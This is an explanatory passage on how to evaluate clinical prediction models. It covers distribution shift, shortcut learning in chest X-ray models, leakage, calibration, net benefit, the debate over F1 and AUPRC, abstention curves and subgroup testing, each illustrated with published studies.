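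Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that used census data to predict whether a person had a job. The model was trained in West Virginia and was right for 70% of people there, but only 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. The researchers knew the reason, because they had removed education from the inputs and people in Maryland tend to have more education. When they put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

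How to repair a model depends on whether its training data leaves out a group of people or just includes too few of them. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, it was right for 66% of the general population, and they had to add data on older people to raise this to 73%. When the training data included all ages but too many young people, they only had to give older people more weight to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

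The method needs cases from the new place with known outcomes, which a hospital may not have until it has run the model for some time. "Changed relation" means a changed relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome, and the Maryland example shows that one missing input can produce it. The boundary between the two parts due to the mix of patients is somewhat arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, so the sum of those parts is safer to interpret than either one alone.

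In tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each input, the main problem appears to be changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, built a testbed called WhyShift from such datasets, which now covers 172 pairs of training and target populations. In the first version, performance dropped sharply in 169 pairs, and a changed relation was the main cause in at least 80% of them. Researchers have mostly worked on changes in inputs. Wang and colleagues also tested algorithms designed to withstand distribution shift and found that they did no better than ordinary ones. Other datasets might give a different share, but a hospital with tabular records should not assume that reweighting its old data will be enough.

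Cai and colleagues found one way a robust method can fail. They studied a model that classified land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. A technique called DANN trains the model to represent old and new images in ways that are hard to tell apart. This reduced the drop in performance caused by changed inputs. But the relationship between the representations and actual land use then differed more between the two periods, and overall accuracy on the new images was no better than with ordinary training.

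### Shortcuts

A model can also do badly elsewhere because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable link to it in other places. The best-known medical example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

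A model trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even for the two original hospitals, the 0.931 overstated how well it did within either one, since the AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined figure was higher because many of its comparisons were between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a model can get those right by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.861.

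A separate model trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the source.

To test whether the pneumonia model relied on this, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients. Pneumonia was equally common in all five, but the team varied how the cases were divided between the two hospital systems.

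| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did better on the internal test the more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, and the results in Indiana were lowest where the imbalance favoured Mount Sinai. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730 and overlaps the one for 0.732. The gap between internal and external results is much better established than the differences within the last column.

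The same problem can arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a model told their images apart without error in the test. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing the make of scanner would help predict the diagnosis.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied a model that received only hip X-rays. Finlayson and colleagues report that it had nevertheless learned to depend on the scanner's brand and model and on the date of the order. Its performance dropped significantly when the researchers compared patients who were alike in these respects. Such a model could therefore become unreliable as soon as a hospital starts using a new scanner.

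A more extreme case arose during the covid-19 pandemic, when many teams took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected people from another. Any difference between the sources therefore separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. One of their datasets combined 408 covid images, taken largely from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 older images from the NIH. The other came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain. When models trained on one dataset were tested on the other, their AUROC fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76.

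The team then took the left-or-right marker from a covid patient's X-ray and put it on the X-ray of somebody without covid. The model's estimated probability that this person had covid rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had far smaller effects. Putting the other person's marker on the covid patient's X-ray lowered the covid patient's estimate only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the marker was one of several cues. Another was the position of the shoulders in the frame.

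DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. A model can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray in almost any hospital. If more men than women have covid in both datasets, a model that relies on sex will pass the external test without detecting the disease. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube will do well on patients who have already been treated but miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. Version 1 of the sepsis alert had the same weakness because it used antibiotic orders as an input.

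Researchers can often prevent shortcuts when they collect the data. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a finished dataset, using "detective" models that each respond to a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the covid images from the others, that property is a possible shortcut, though the check finds only properties that someone thought to test. The detectives could separate the images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not those in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

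### Models that tie on the test set

Suppose a developer trains the same model five times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point. The five versions may get almost the same test score but have learned different rules. One might rely mostly on the lungs and another mostly on the marker in the corner of the image. Testing does not reveal the difference, because both rules give the right answer on the test data.

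Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification in a 2020 paper. They trained sets of models that differed only in such arbitrary choices and scored about equally on ordinary test data. They then ran stress tests, using deliberately different data such as retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set. The models' scores varied far more on the stress tests than on the ordinary ones.

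The covid models also varied more on external images than on internal ones. DeGrave and colleagues trained several copies of each model, and the internal AUROCs were 0.992 and 0.995, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.003. On external images the standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.05, roughly seven and seventeen times as large. Part of this spread may come from the data, because each copy was trained on a different random division of the images. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that researchers usually publish directions for building a model instead of the model itself, and that "a whole range of models" can result because training is partly random.

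Underspecification matters for reporting because an external result describes only the trained copy that was tested. If the developer retrains the model next year with the same code and gets the same internal score, the old external result may no longer apply. Developers can measure this risk by training several copies and reporting how much their external scores vary.

### Scores that were never real

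In all the cases so far, the internal score measured something correctly, but leakage makes the score too high from the beginning. The model would then perform worse in use than its score, even at the same hospital. Leakage can come from inputs that reveal the outcome, like the antibiotic orders in the first sepsis alert, or from test cases that reach the model during training.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed leakage in 2022 and found that it affected hundreds of papers across 17 fields. An appendix to *REFORMS*, the checklist by Kapoor and colleagues, lists the survey among other reviews, one of which found leakage in 21 of 24 papers on predicting premature birth.

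In 11 of the 24 studies, the researchers made the mistake of balancing the data before setting aside the test cases. Premature births are a minority of the data, so researchers often add copies or close imitations of them to balance the two groups. This is harmless once the test cases have been set aside, but if the data is divided at random afterward, copies of the same birth end up in both the training and test sets. With ten copies of each case and a fifth of the data reserved for testing, almost every copied case in the test set also has a copy in the training set. The model can then score well by memorizing those copies.

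Some researchers have no separate test set. Of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes, 45 reported only how well the model fitted the data used to build it. Other researchers merge public datasets without realising that two of them contain the same images, a problem reviewers found among the covid models.

Leakage is easy to mistake for distribution shift, because an inflated internal score makes an accurate external score look like a decline. Cai and colleagues' method would wrongly report a changed relation between patients' features and their outcomes, because the model would seem to make more errors at the new hospital on the same kinds of patient. Developers therefore need to rule out leakage before they attribute the decline to the new hospital.

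### Do good scores carry over?

A buyer with no external results might still hope that the model with the best internal score will also be the best elsewhere, and there is evidence for this. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of ten datasets in which the training and test cases differ in realistic ways, for instance because they come from different hospitals or different wildlife cameras. Ordinary models did substantially worse on the shifted data. The same year John Miller and colleagues, in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on several of these datasets and on standard collections of photographs. They found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data often had higher accuracy on shifted data too, with the points lying close to a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale.

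Miller and colleagues already knew of exceptions. The relationship was weak for one of the WILDS datasets, which is used to test tumour detection in tissue slides from different hospitals. Wang and colleagues later showed that it can also fail to hold in tabular data when the relation between inputs and outcome changes. This was the most common kind of change in their testbed. The results from Zech and colleagues' five training sets are a more extreme exception, since the model with the highest internal AUROC (0.899) had the lowest AUROC in Indiana (0.641). However, those models had different training data, while Miller and colleagues mostly compared different models trained on the same data.

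More recent evidence is mixed. *TabFSBench* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied tabular models when the set of available inputs changes, and again found that models that performed better under normal conditions tended to perform better after the change. Performance also fell in proportion to the importance of the inputs affected. As a rough guide, a hospital that does not record one of a model's inputs can expect a larger drop in performance if that input is important than if it is minor.

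Even if models' performance on the original and new populations lay exactly on a line, a buyer could use the line only to rank the models. A hospital could not use it to predict how much the chosen model's performance will drop, because someone has to test models on the new population to find the line.

### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

A 2026 test of a model that sorts pregnant women by risk shows how several of these problems can appear together. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The model uses age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature, plus three measures of circulation derived from these. Its developers had tested it on public datasets from Asia. Researchers then applied it to 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

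| | Internal test | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.964 (0.955 to 0.972) | 0.865 (0.822 to 0.905) |
| Average calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |

At the same specificity, the model now missed about a quarter of the high-risk women instead of one in 23, although its AUROC of 0.865 would be respectable on its own. Predicted risks differed from observed frequencies by an average of 23 percentage points (the calibration error), so a doctor could not read the scores as actual risks.

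The model performed worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC there was 0.581, and it flagged two thirds of the women who were not at high risk. The highest-glucose group contained only about 127 records, and the confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.430 (worse than guessing) to 0.732 (moderate accuracy).

The choice of training data made a large difference. Models trained on one public source kept an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another fell to 0.816. The researchers had also removed 1,987 duplicate records, which could otherwise have caused leakage. Here too, the complex combination of methods did not keep its advantage, and logistic regression, a much simpler model, held up better.

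These figures do not show what caused the drop. High-risk pregnancies may have been more or less common in the Nigerian hospitals, staff may have defined them differently, or the same blood glucose may have indicated a different risk. Yesil recommends recalibrating the model on local records, which could bring the predicted risks closer to the observed ones. But the usual recalibration methods keep patients in the same order of predicted risk, so they would do little for the women with high blood glucose, whom the model could barely rank.

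## Which performance measures reveal a failure?

Reporting only the maternal-risk model's AUROC in Nigeria would have left out how far its predicted risks were off. *AI metrics taxonomy aims to standardise medical evaluation* reports that a 2026 taxonomy lists 207 measures for medical AI. A few of them are enough to detect most failures, provided the reader knows what each one does not measure.

### AUROC and wrong risk levels

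AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model correctly estimates four patients' risks of infection as 4%, 12%, 15% and 30%. A software fault then doubles the estimates to 8%, 24%, 30% and 60%. AUROC doesn't change, because the patients are still in the same order. But if the hospital treats patients whose estimated risk is at least 20%, it now treats three of the four instead of one, and it tells the last patient that she probably has an infection when her actual risk is 30%.

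An error in the other direction can be more dangerous. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's risk estimates by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but even women who almost certainly had cancer would fall below the threshold for more extensive surgery.

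A low AUROC still indicates a problem, because neither a new threshold nor the usual recalibration can fix a poor ranking. But a high AUROC does not show that a model is useful. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC could, because usefulness depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Accuracy when the outcome is rare

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. For the 1,000 patients in the first table, it is (40 + 855)/1,000, or 89.5%. A model that never raised an alert would score 95%, because 950 of the patients are not ill.

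*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict which of 17,018 covid patients in Brazilian hospitals would need dialysis. About 9.5% did, so predicting that nobody would need it would be about 90.5% accurate.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 37% | 54% |
| 20% | 89.0% | 70% | 45% |
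| 10% | 86.5% | 84% | 40% |

A team that chose its threshold by accuracy would pick 50% and miss nearly two thirds of the patients who needed dialysis.

Accuracy is a fair measure of a model's value only if a missed case and a false alarm do equal harm, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the health conference.

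### Calibration: intercept, slope and plot

Calibration measures would detect the doubled risks. The simplest compares the number of cases a model predicts with the number that occur. In a test of ADNEX on 894 women, the predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 of the women had cancer.

The calibration intercept measures this error as the constant that must be added to the logarithm of every patient's odds to make the average predicted risk match the observed rate. Zero is ideal, a positive value means that the predicted risks are too low, and a negative value means that they are too high. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of roughly 20%. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for the more extensive operation, so a woman with a predicted risk of 8% might have had the less extensive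 one although her real risk was well above the threshold.

The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread too widely or too narrowly. It is the multiplier for the predicted log odds that best fits the outcomes, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low, often because the model fitted accidental patterns in its training data. The dialysis model had a slope of 0.60. Correcting for the slope alone changes a predicted 90% to about 79% and a predicted 2% to about 9%. The error in the low prediction may matter more to patients, because a doctor could leave someone with a predicted risk of 2% in a hospital without dialysis. A slope above 1 means that predictions are too close to the average, so a patient at high risk gets a moderate prediction.

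A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Where the curve is below the diagonal, the predicted risks are too high, and where it is above, they are too low. A model can have a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 and still be wrong in places, for instance too high around 15% and too low around 40%. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 15%, the first error leads to unnecessary treatment, while the second may not affect their decisions.

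Van Calster and colleagues consider the plot by far the most informative check of calibration, and Collins and colleagues also recommend one with a smoothed curve. An average calibration error, like the 23 points in Nigeria, does not show whether the women's predicted risks were too high or too low. Some papers report a significance test for poor calibration, which is worse because a small study can have too few patients to detect a serious error, while a very large one can get a significant result from a trivial error.

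### Net benefit

A hospital could know a model's AUROC and calibration without knowing whether to use it. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, addresses that decision. The user must state the risk at which they would act. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example: if missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, a doctor should operate when the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

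For n patients, with TP true alerts and FP false ones:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The last fraction is the weight of a false alert relative to a true one. Someone who would act at a risk of 10% accepts nine false alerts for each true one, so each false alert subtracts a ninth of what a true alert adds. For the table of 1,000 patients, the net benefit is 40/1,000 − (95/1,000) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.029. Flagging everyone would find all 50 ill patients but also raise 950 false alerts, for a net benefit of about −0.056. Flagging nobody always gives zero.

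| Risk at which one would act | The model | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.029 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.016 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.001 | −0.357 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.029 is equivalent to 29 true alerts per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. If an alert leads only to a blood test, staff may be willing to act at a 10% risk, and the hospital should use the model. If it leads to a transfer to intensive care, they may want a risk of at least 30%, and at that threshold the false alerts cancel out the whole benefit.

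The model breaks even at 29.6%, which is its PPV. The break-even point always equals the PPV, because net benefit is positive only when the PPV is above p. Readers can therefore roughly check whether a model has a net benefit by comparing the PPV stated in a paper with p. At the second hospital, where only 1% of patients had the infection, the PPV was 7.5%. For staff who would act at 10%, the net benefit is −0.003, so they would do better without the alerts.

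These calculations keep the alerts fixed while p changes, because the table has counts for only one score threshold. A hospital that would act at 10% should also set the alert at 10%, which changes the number of true and false alerts. A decision curve resets the alert threshold in this way for each p across a range. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the curve's axes as "preference" and "benefit", and recommending a model if it has the highest benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%.

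The comparison with flagging everyone matters most when the outcome is common. Nearly half the women assessed with ADNEX had cancer, so giving all of them the more extensive operation would have had a net benefit of about 0.428 at a threshold of 10%. ADNEX's net benefit of 0.443 was only about 0.015 higher, even though it looks far better than 0.029.

Net benefit is calculated from counts of true and false positives. Alerts that come too late to help still count as true positives, so net benefit can overstate a model's usefulness.

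### The dispute over F1 and precision-recall curves

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every report include the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same four.

They judged the 32 measures by two criteria. First, no incorrect model should have a better expected score than a model with the correct risks. Second, a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the harms of errors properly. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only F1 met neither. F1, which is popular in machine learning, combines PPV and sensitivity into one number, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of missed cases.

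Van Calster and colleagues showed the problem by recalibrating ADNEX on the test data, which made its predicted risks more accurate. The results below use a threshold of 10%, and the counts after recalibration are calculated from the sensitivity and specificity.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 434 | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumours flagged, of 460 | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
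| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

After recalibration, the model detected 13 more cancers but also produced 105 more false positives. For anyone who accepts nine false positives per cancer detected, 13 more cancers justify up to 117 more false positives, so recalibration was a slight improvement, even though F1 and accuracy both fell sharply.

Many researchers still prefer F1 or the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") at every threshold. They argue that when an outcome is rare, the many easy negatives keep AUROC high even if the model finds few of the positive cases. *VAE-Inf* (2026), on methods for imbalanced data such as card fraud, repeats this argument for using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports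 an approximation of AUPRC alongside AUROC because it describes performance among the patients with the highest scores.

Ventura and colleagues use their own models to argue that AUROC can obscure poor performance. Their dialysis model had an AUROC of 0.928 but a sensitivity of 37%. For a second model, which predicted deaths, one method of rebalancing the training data cut F1 from 0.721 to 0.345 but AUROC only from 0.945 to 0.809. They also object that decision curves do not show how errors divide between patients with and without the outcome.

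That last objection is correct, and it is a good reason to report sensitivity and PPV next to net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues allow. The rest of the evidence is weaker. The dialysis model's sensitivity was 37% at the 50% threshold but 84% at the 10% threshold. The fall in AUROC was not small either, since the share of wrongly ranked pairs more than tripled, from 5.5% to 19.1%. MedCalc's *Precision–Recall Curves* explains that the chance level on a precision-recall plot is a horizontal line at the outcome's frequency, which is 9.5% here. Ventura and colleagues instead describe the model's curve as close to random because it approached the diagonal, although its PPV was still 40% when it found 84% of the cases.

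*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter. If a model ranks two neighbouring cases in the wrong order, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more if they are near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a chemist who can test only the most promising molecules, but not cancer screening, where the patients whom a model misses are those with low scores.

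AUPRC can also favour groups in which the outcome is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with outcome rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made the change to the scores that most improved one measure, either AUROC or AUPRC. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, whereas choosing by AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, worsened the ranking in the lower-rate group. The effect was mild on real datasets, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates. The team also found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for rare outcomes, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

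The argument for using precision and recall is most convincing when capacity is fixed. If a team can visit only 20 patients a day, the model's usefulness depends on how many of the 20 highest-scoring patients are ill. Flores and colleagues recommend precision among the highest-scoring cases for this situation, and net benefit where staff can decide about each patient separately.

Critics of F1 disagree about what should replace it. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, object that F1 changes with the frequency of the disease. They would choose models by average net benefit, or by an AUROC limited to the thresholds that doctors would use. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the usual partial AUROC, which sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. Requiring 90% sensitivity can mean acting at a 15% risk in one hospital and a 2% risk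 in another, which implies that the two hospitals weigh the same harm very differently.

### How uncertain is the figure?

Researchers often calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping. The researchers testing ADNEX drew 894 women at random from the 894 in the test, putting each one back, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They calculated the AUROC of this sample and repeated the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results, from 0.894 to 0.927, formed the confidence interval. If a model scores each patient many times, as the sepsis alert does, researchers should draw patients with all their scores instead of drawing single scores. Scores from one patient resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

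Cabitza and colleagues complain that medical papers often give scores to two or three decimal places without a confidence interval. When the outcome is rare, the number of people who have it matters more than the total number of people in the test. Early guidance asked for at least 100 to 200 people with the outcome, while the pneumonia test in Indiana had 39.

Bootstrapping simulates repeating the test on similar patients at the same hospital, so the resulting interval contains no information about other hospitals. The maternal-risk model's AUROC in Nigeria was far below the interval from its internal test. Testing more patients from the original sources would have narrowed that interval without moving it closer to the Nigerian result.

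Only results from several sites can show how much sites differ. Version 2 of the sepsis alert had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 in four health systems. If these were a random sample of health systems, a rough 95% range for the AUROC in a fifth would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. The range is wide because it is based on only four systems, but it is a better guide to what a fifth could expect than the narrow interval from any one of them.

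Bootstrapping the test data also keeps the model fixed, so the interval leaves out the kind of variation seen between retrained copies of the covid models.

Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for net benefit, where the use of intervals is debated. A hospital must either use the alert or not, and on a strict reading of decision theory it should choose the option with the higher expected benefit, however small or uncertain the difference. An interval can still help the hospital decide whether to run a larger test first.

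### Models that may abstain

Some models can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Such a model can easily lower its error rate by declining the hard cases. A risk-coverage curve exposes this by plotting the error rate among the cases answered (the risk) against the share of cases answered (the coverage).

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a tester sorts the cases by the model's confidence. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong, a risk of 15% at full coverage. Among the 800 answers with the highest confidence, 64 are wrong, so the risk is 8% at 80% coverage. Among the top 500, 10 are wrong, so the risk is 2% at 50% coverage. A hospital that can tolerate an error rate of 2% would need people to handle the other half of the questions. If the top 500 had contained 75 errors, the risk would still be 15%. The model's confidence would then be unrelated to whether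 it was right, and abstaining would create work without reducing the error rate.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose reporting risk-coverage behaviour for language-model systems, along with costs and the number of cases passed to people. One of their examples shows why comparisons must include coverage. The first system completes 20% of requests correctly at one cent per request, and the second completes 90% at ten cents. If each correct result is worth a dollar, the first system returns 20 times its cost and the second only nine times, but the second gains 80 cents per request after costs, compared with 19 cents for the first.

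Like accuracy, the ordinary curve has the weakness of counting all errors equally. A badly reworded meeting note and an unauthorised action on a customer's account each count as one error. Abbas and colleagues would set a separate limit on the probability of each severe kind of failure, and no saving elsewhere could make up for exceeding it.

### A minimal set of figures

The measures below start from Van Calster and colleagues' four recommendations and add what the alert's users and other hospitals need. They would not reveal leakage, because a model built with access to the answers can do well on all of them.

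| Figure to report | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| AUROC, with a confidence interval | The model often ranks healthy patients above ill ones |
| Calibration plot, with intercept and slope | Predicted risks are too high, too low or too extreme |
| Predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome | Many ill patients get very low risks, or almost everyone gets a similar one |
| Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and alerts per 1,000 patients, at a stated threshold | The model misses too many cases or raises too many false alerts |
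| Net benefit across the reasonable thresholds, compared with flagging everyone and nobody | Patients would do better under a simpler policy |
| AUROC and calibration at each site, and for several retrained copies | The good result depended on one hospital or one training run |
| Risk-coverage curve, if the model may abstain | The model is wrong as often when its confidence is high as when it is low |

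## How should performance in subgroups be tested and reported?

A tester can calculate every figure in the last table separately for each group of patients, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to choose the groups and measures, find enough cases, and work out what any differences mean.

### Choosing the groups and the measures

Testers should write down which groups they will compare before they see any results. Chance alone makes a model look worse in some groups, so a tester who chooses groups after seeing the results will nearly always have a gap to report. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which search through many groups. They consider most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations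 exploratory. Software can do the searching, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) did for groups with poor calibration, but testers then need new data to confirm any gap it finds.

A group is worth putting on the list if the model may fail there for a technical reason, as when kidney disease changes the blood results the model relies on. A group is also worth including if it may already get worse care, because a gap in performance would add to that disadvantage.

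The choice of measure depends on which error does more harm. If a model sorts X-rays so that doctors see ill patients first, the worse error is to call an ill patient healthy. But a group with more missed cases may also have fewer false alarms, so a report should give the rates of both. It should give error rates and not only success rates, because differences between high success rates look small. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, error rates of 1% and 10% differ by only nine percentage points, but people in the second group are ten times as likely to suffer the error.

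Groups often differ in other ways that affect a model's performance. In tests by the American standards agency NIST, face-recognition systems failed more often to match photographs of Asian people than those of Black or white people. NIST noted that the cause might be the time between the two photographs being compared, which also differed between the groups. A tester can hold such a factor constant, but that can hide a real gap. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit photographs would miss this gap.

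### How many cases are enough?

The number of ill patients matters more than the total number of patients, both in a subgroup and in the whole test. These results are made up, and the groups overlap.

| Group | Ill patients | Flagged | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 500 | 400 | 80% (76% to 83%) |
| 70 and over | 100 | 70 | 70% (60% to 78%) |
| Dialysis in a clinic | 20 | 16 | 80% (58% to 92%) |
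| Dialysis at home | 3 | 2 | Too few to judge (21% to 94%) |

The model flagged 80% of the ill patients under 70 and 80% of those who have dialysis in a clinic, but the second figure is too imprecise to be much use. The true figure for the clinic group could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. To estimate it as precisely as the figure for patients under 70, the team would need 500 ill patients on dialysis. If 5% of dialysis patients have the infection, the team would have to test about 10,000 of them.

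To compare two groups, the tester should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because many readers take any overlap between the groups' separate intervals to mean that the groups might not differ. The intervals for the two age groups overlap slightly, but the interval for the ten-point difference runs from just above zero to about 20 points, so the model probably misses more of the older patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%, a team would need about 290 ill patients in each group.

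The home dialysis row should stay in the report. If the team deleted it, readers might assume that the model works for these patients, and if the team merged it with the clinic row, readers could not tell that the test provided almost no evidence about them. The interval also needs a method that suits small numbers, such as Wilson's, which is used here. If the model had flagged all three patients, the usual textbook formula would have given an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would have given 44% to 100%.

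### Intersections of groups

Testing by sex and by skin colour separately can miss a failure that affects only women with dark skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed this with three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Women with darker skin made up 4.4% and 7.4% of two existing test sets, so even an error rate of 35% among them would have added less than three percentage points to the overall rate. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. They tested the programs in April and May 2017.

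| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Face++ misclassified 0.7% of men with darker skin and 34.5% of women with darker skin, so the combined error rate of 16.5% is far from the rate for either group. The test set contained about 270 women with darker skin, so these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

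Photographs from some of the African parliaments were of lower quality, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the 437 South African photographs, which were consistent in lighting and pose. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the women with darker skin in these photographs and nobody else. However, only about 27 of the photographs showed women with lighter skin, and finding no errors in 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to 12%.

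These results are for products from 2017. Barocas and colleagues report that the companies reduced the disparities after the study, and that one later stopped developing face-analysis software.

Subgroups quickly become small when they are defined by several attributes. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so a test with 1,000 ill patients has an average of 25 in each. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) calculated which of 158 subgroups of intensive care patients were large enough to compare two models reliably. Three quarters of the subgroups defined by a single attribute were large enough, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

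### Many comparisons and many models

A tester who compares 40 groups, each at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about two false findings if the model works equally well in all of them. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so here only results with a p-value below 0.00125 would count. This prevents most false findings but also misses real gaps in small groups, which is another reason to keep the list of groups short. Adu Bonsu used a method that misses fewer real gaps because it resamples the patients to account for the overlap between groups.

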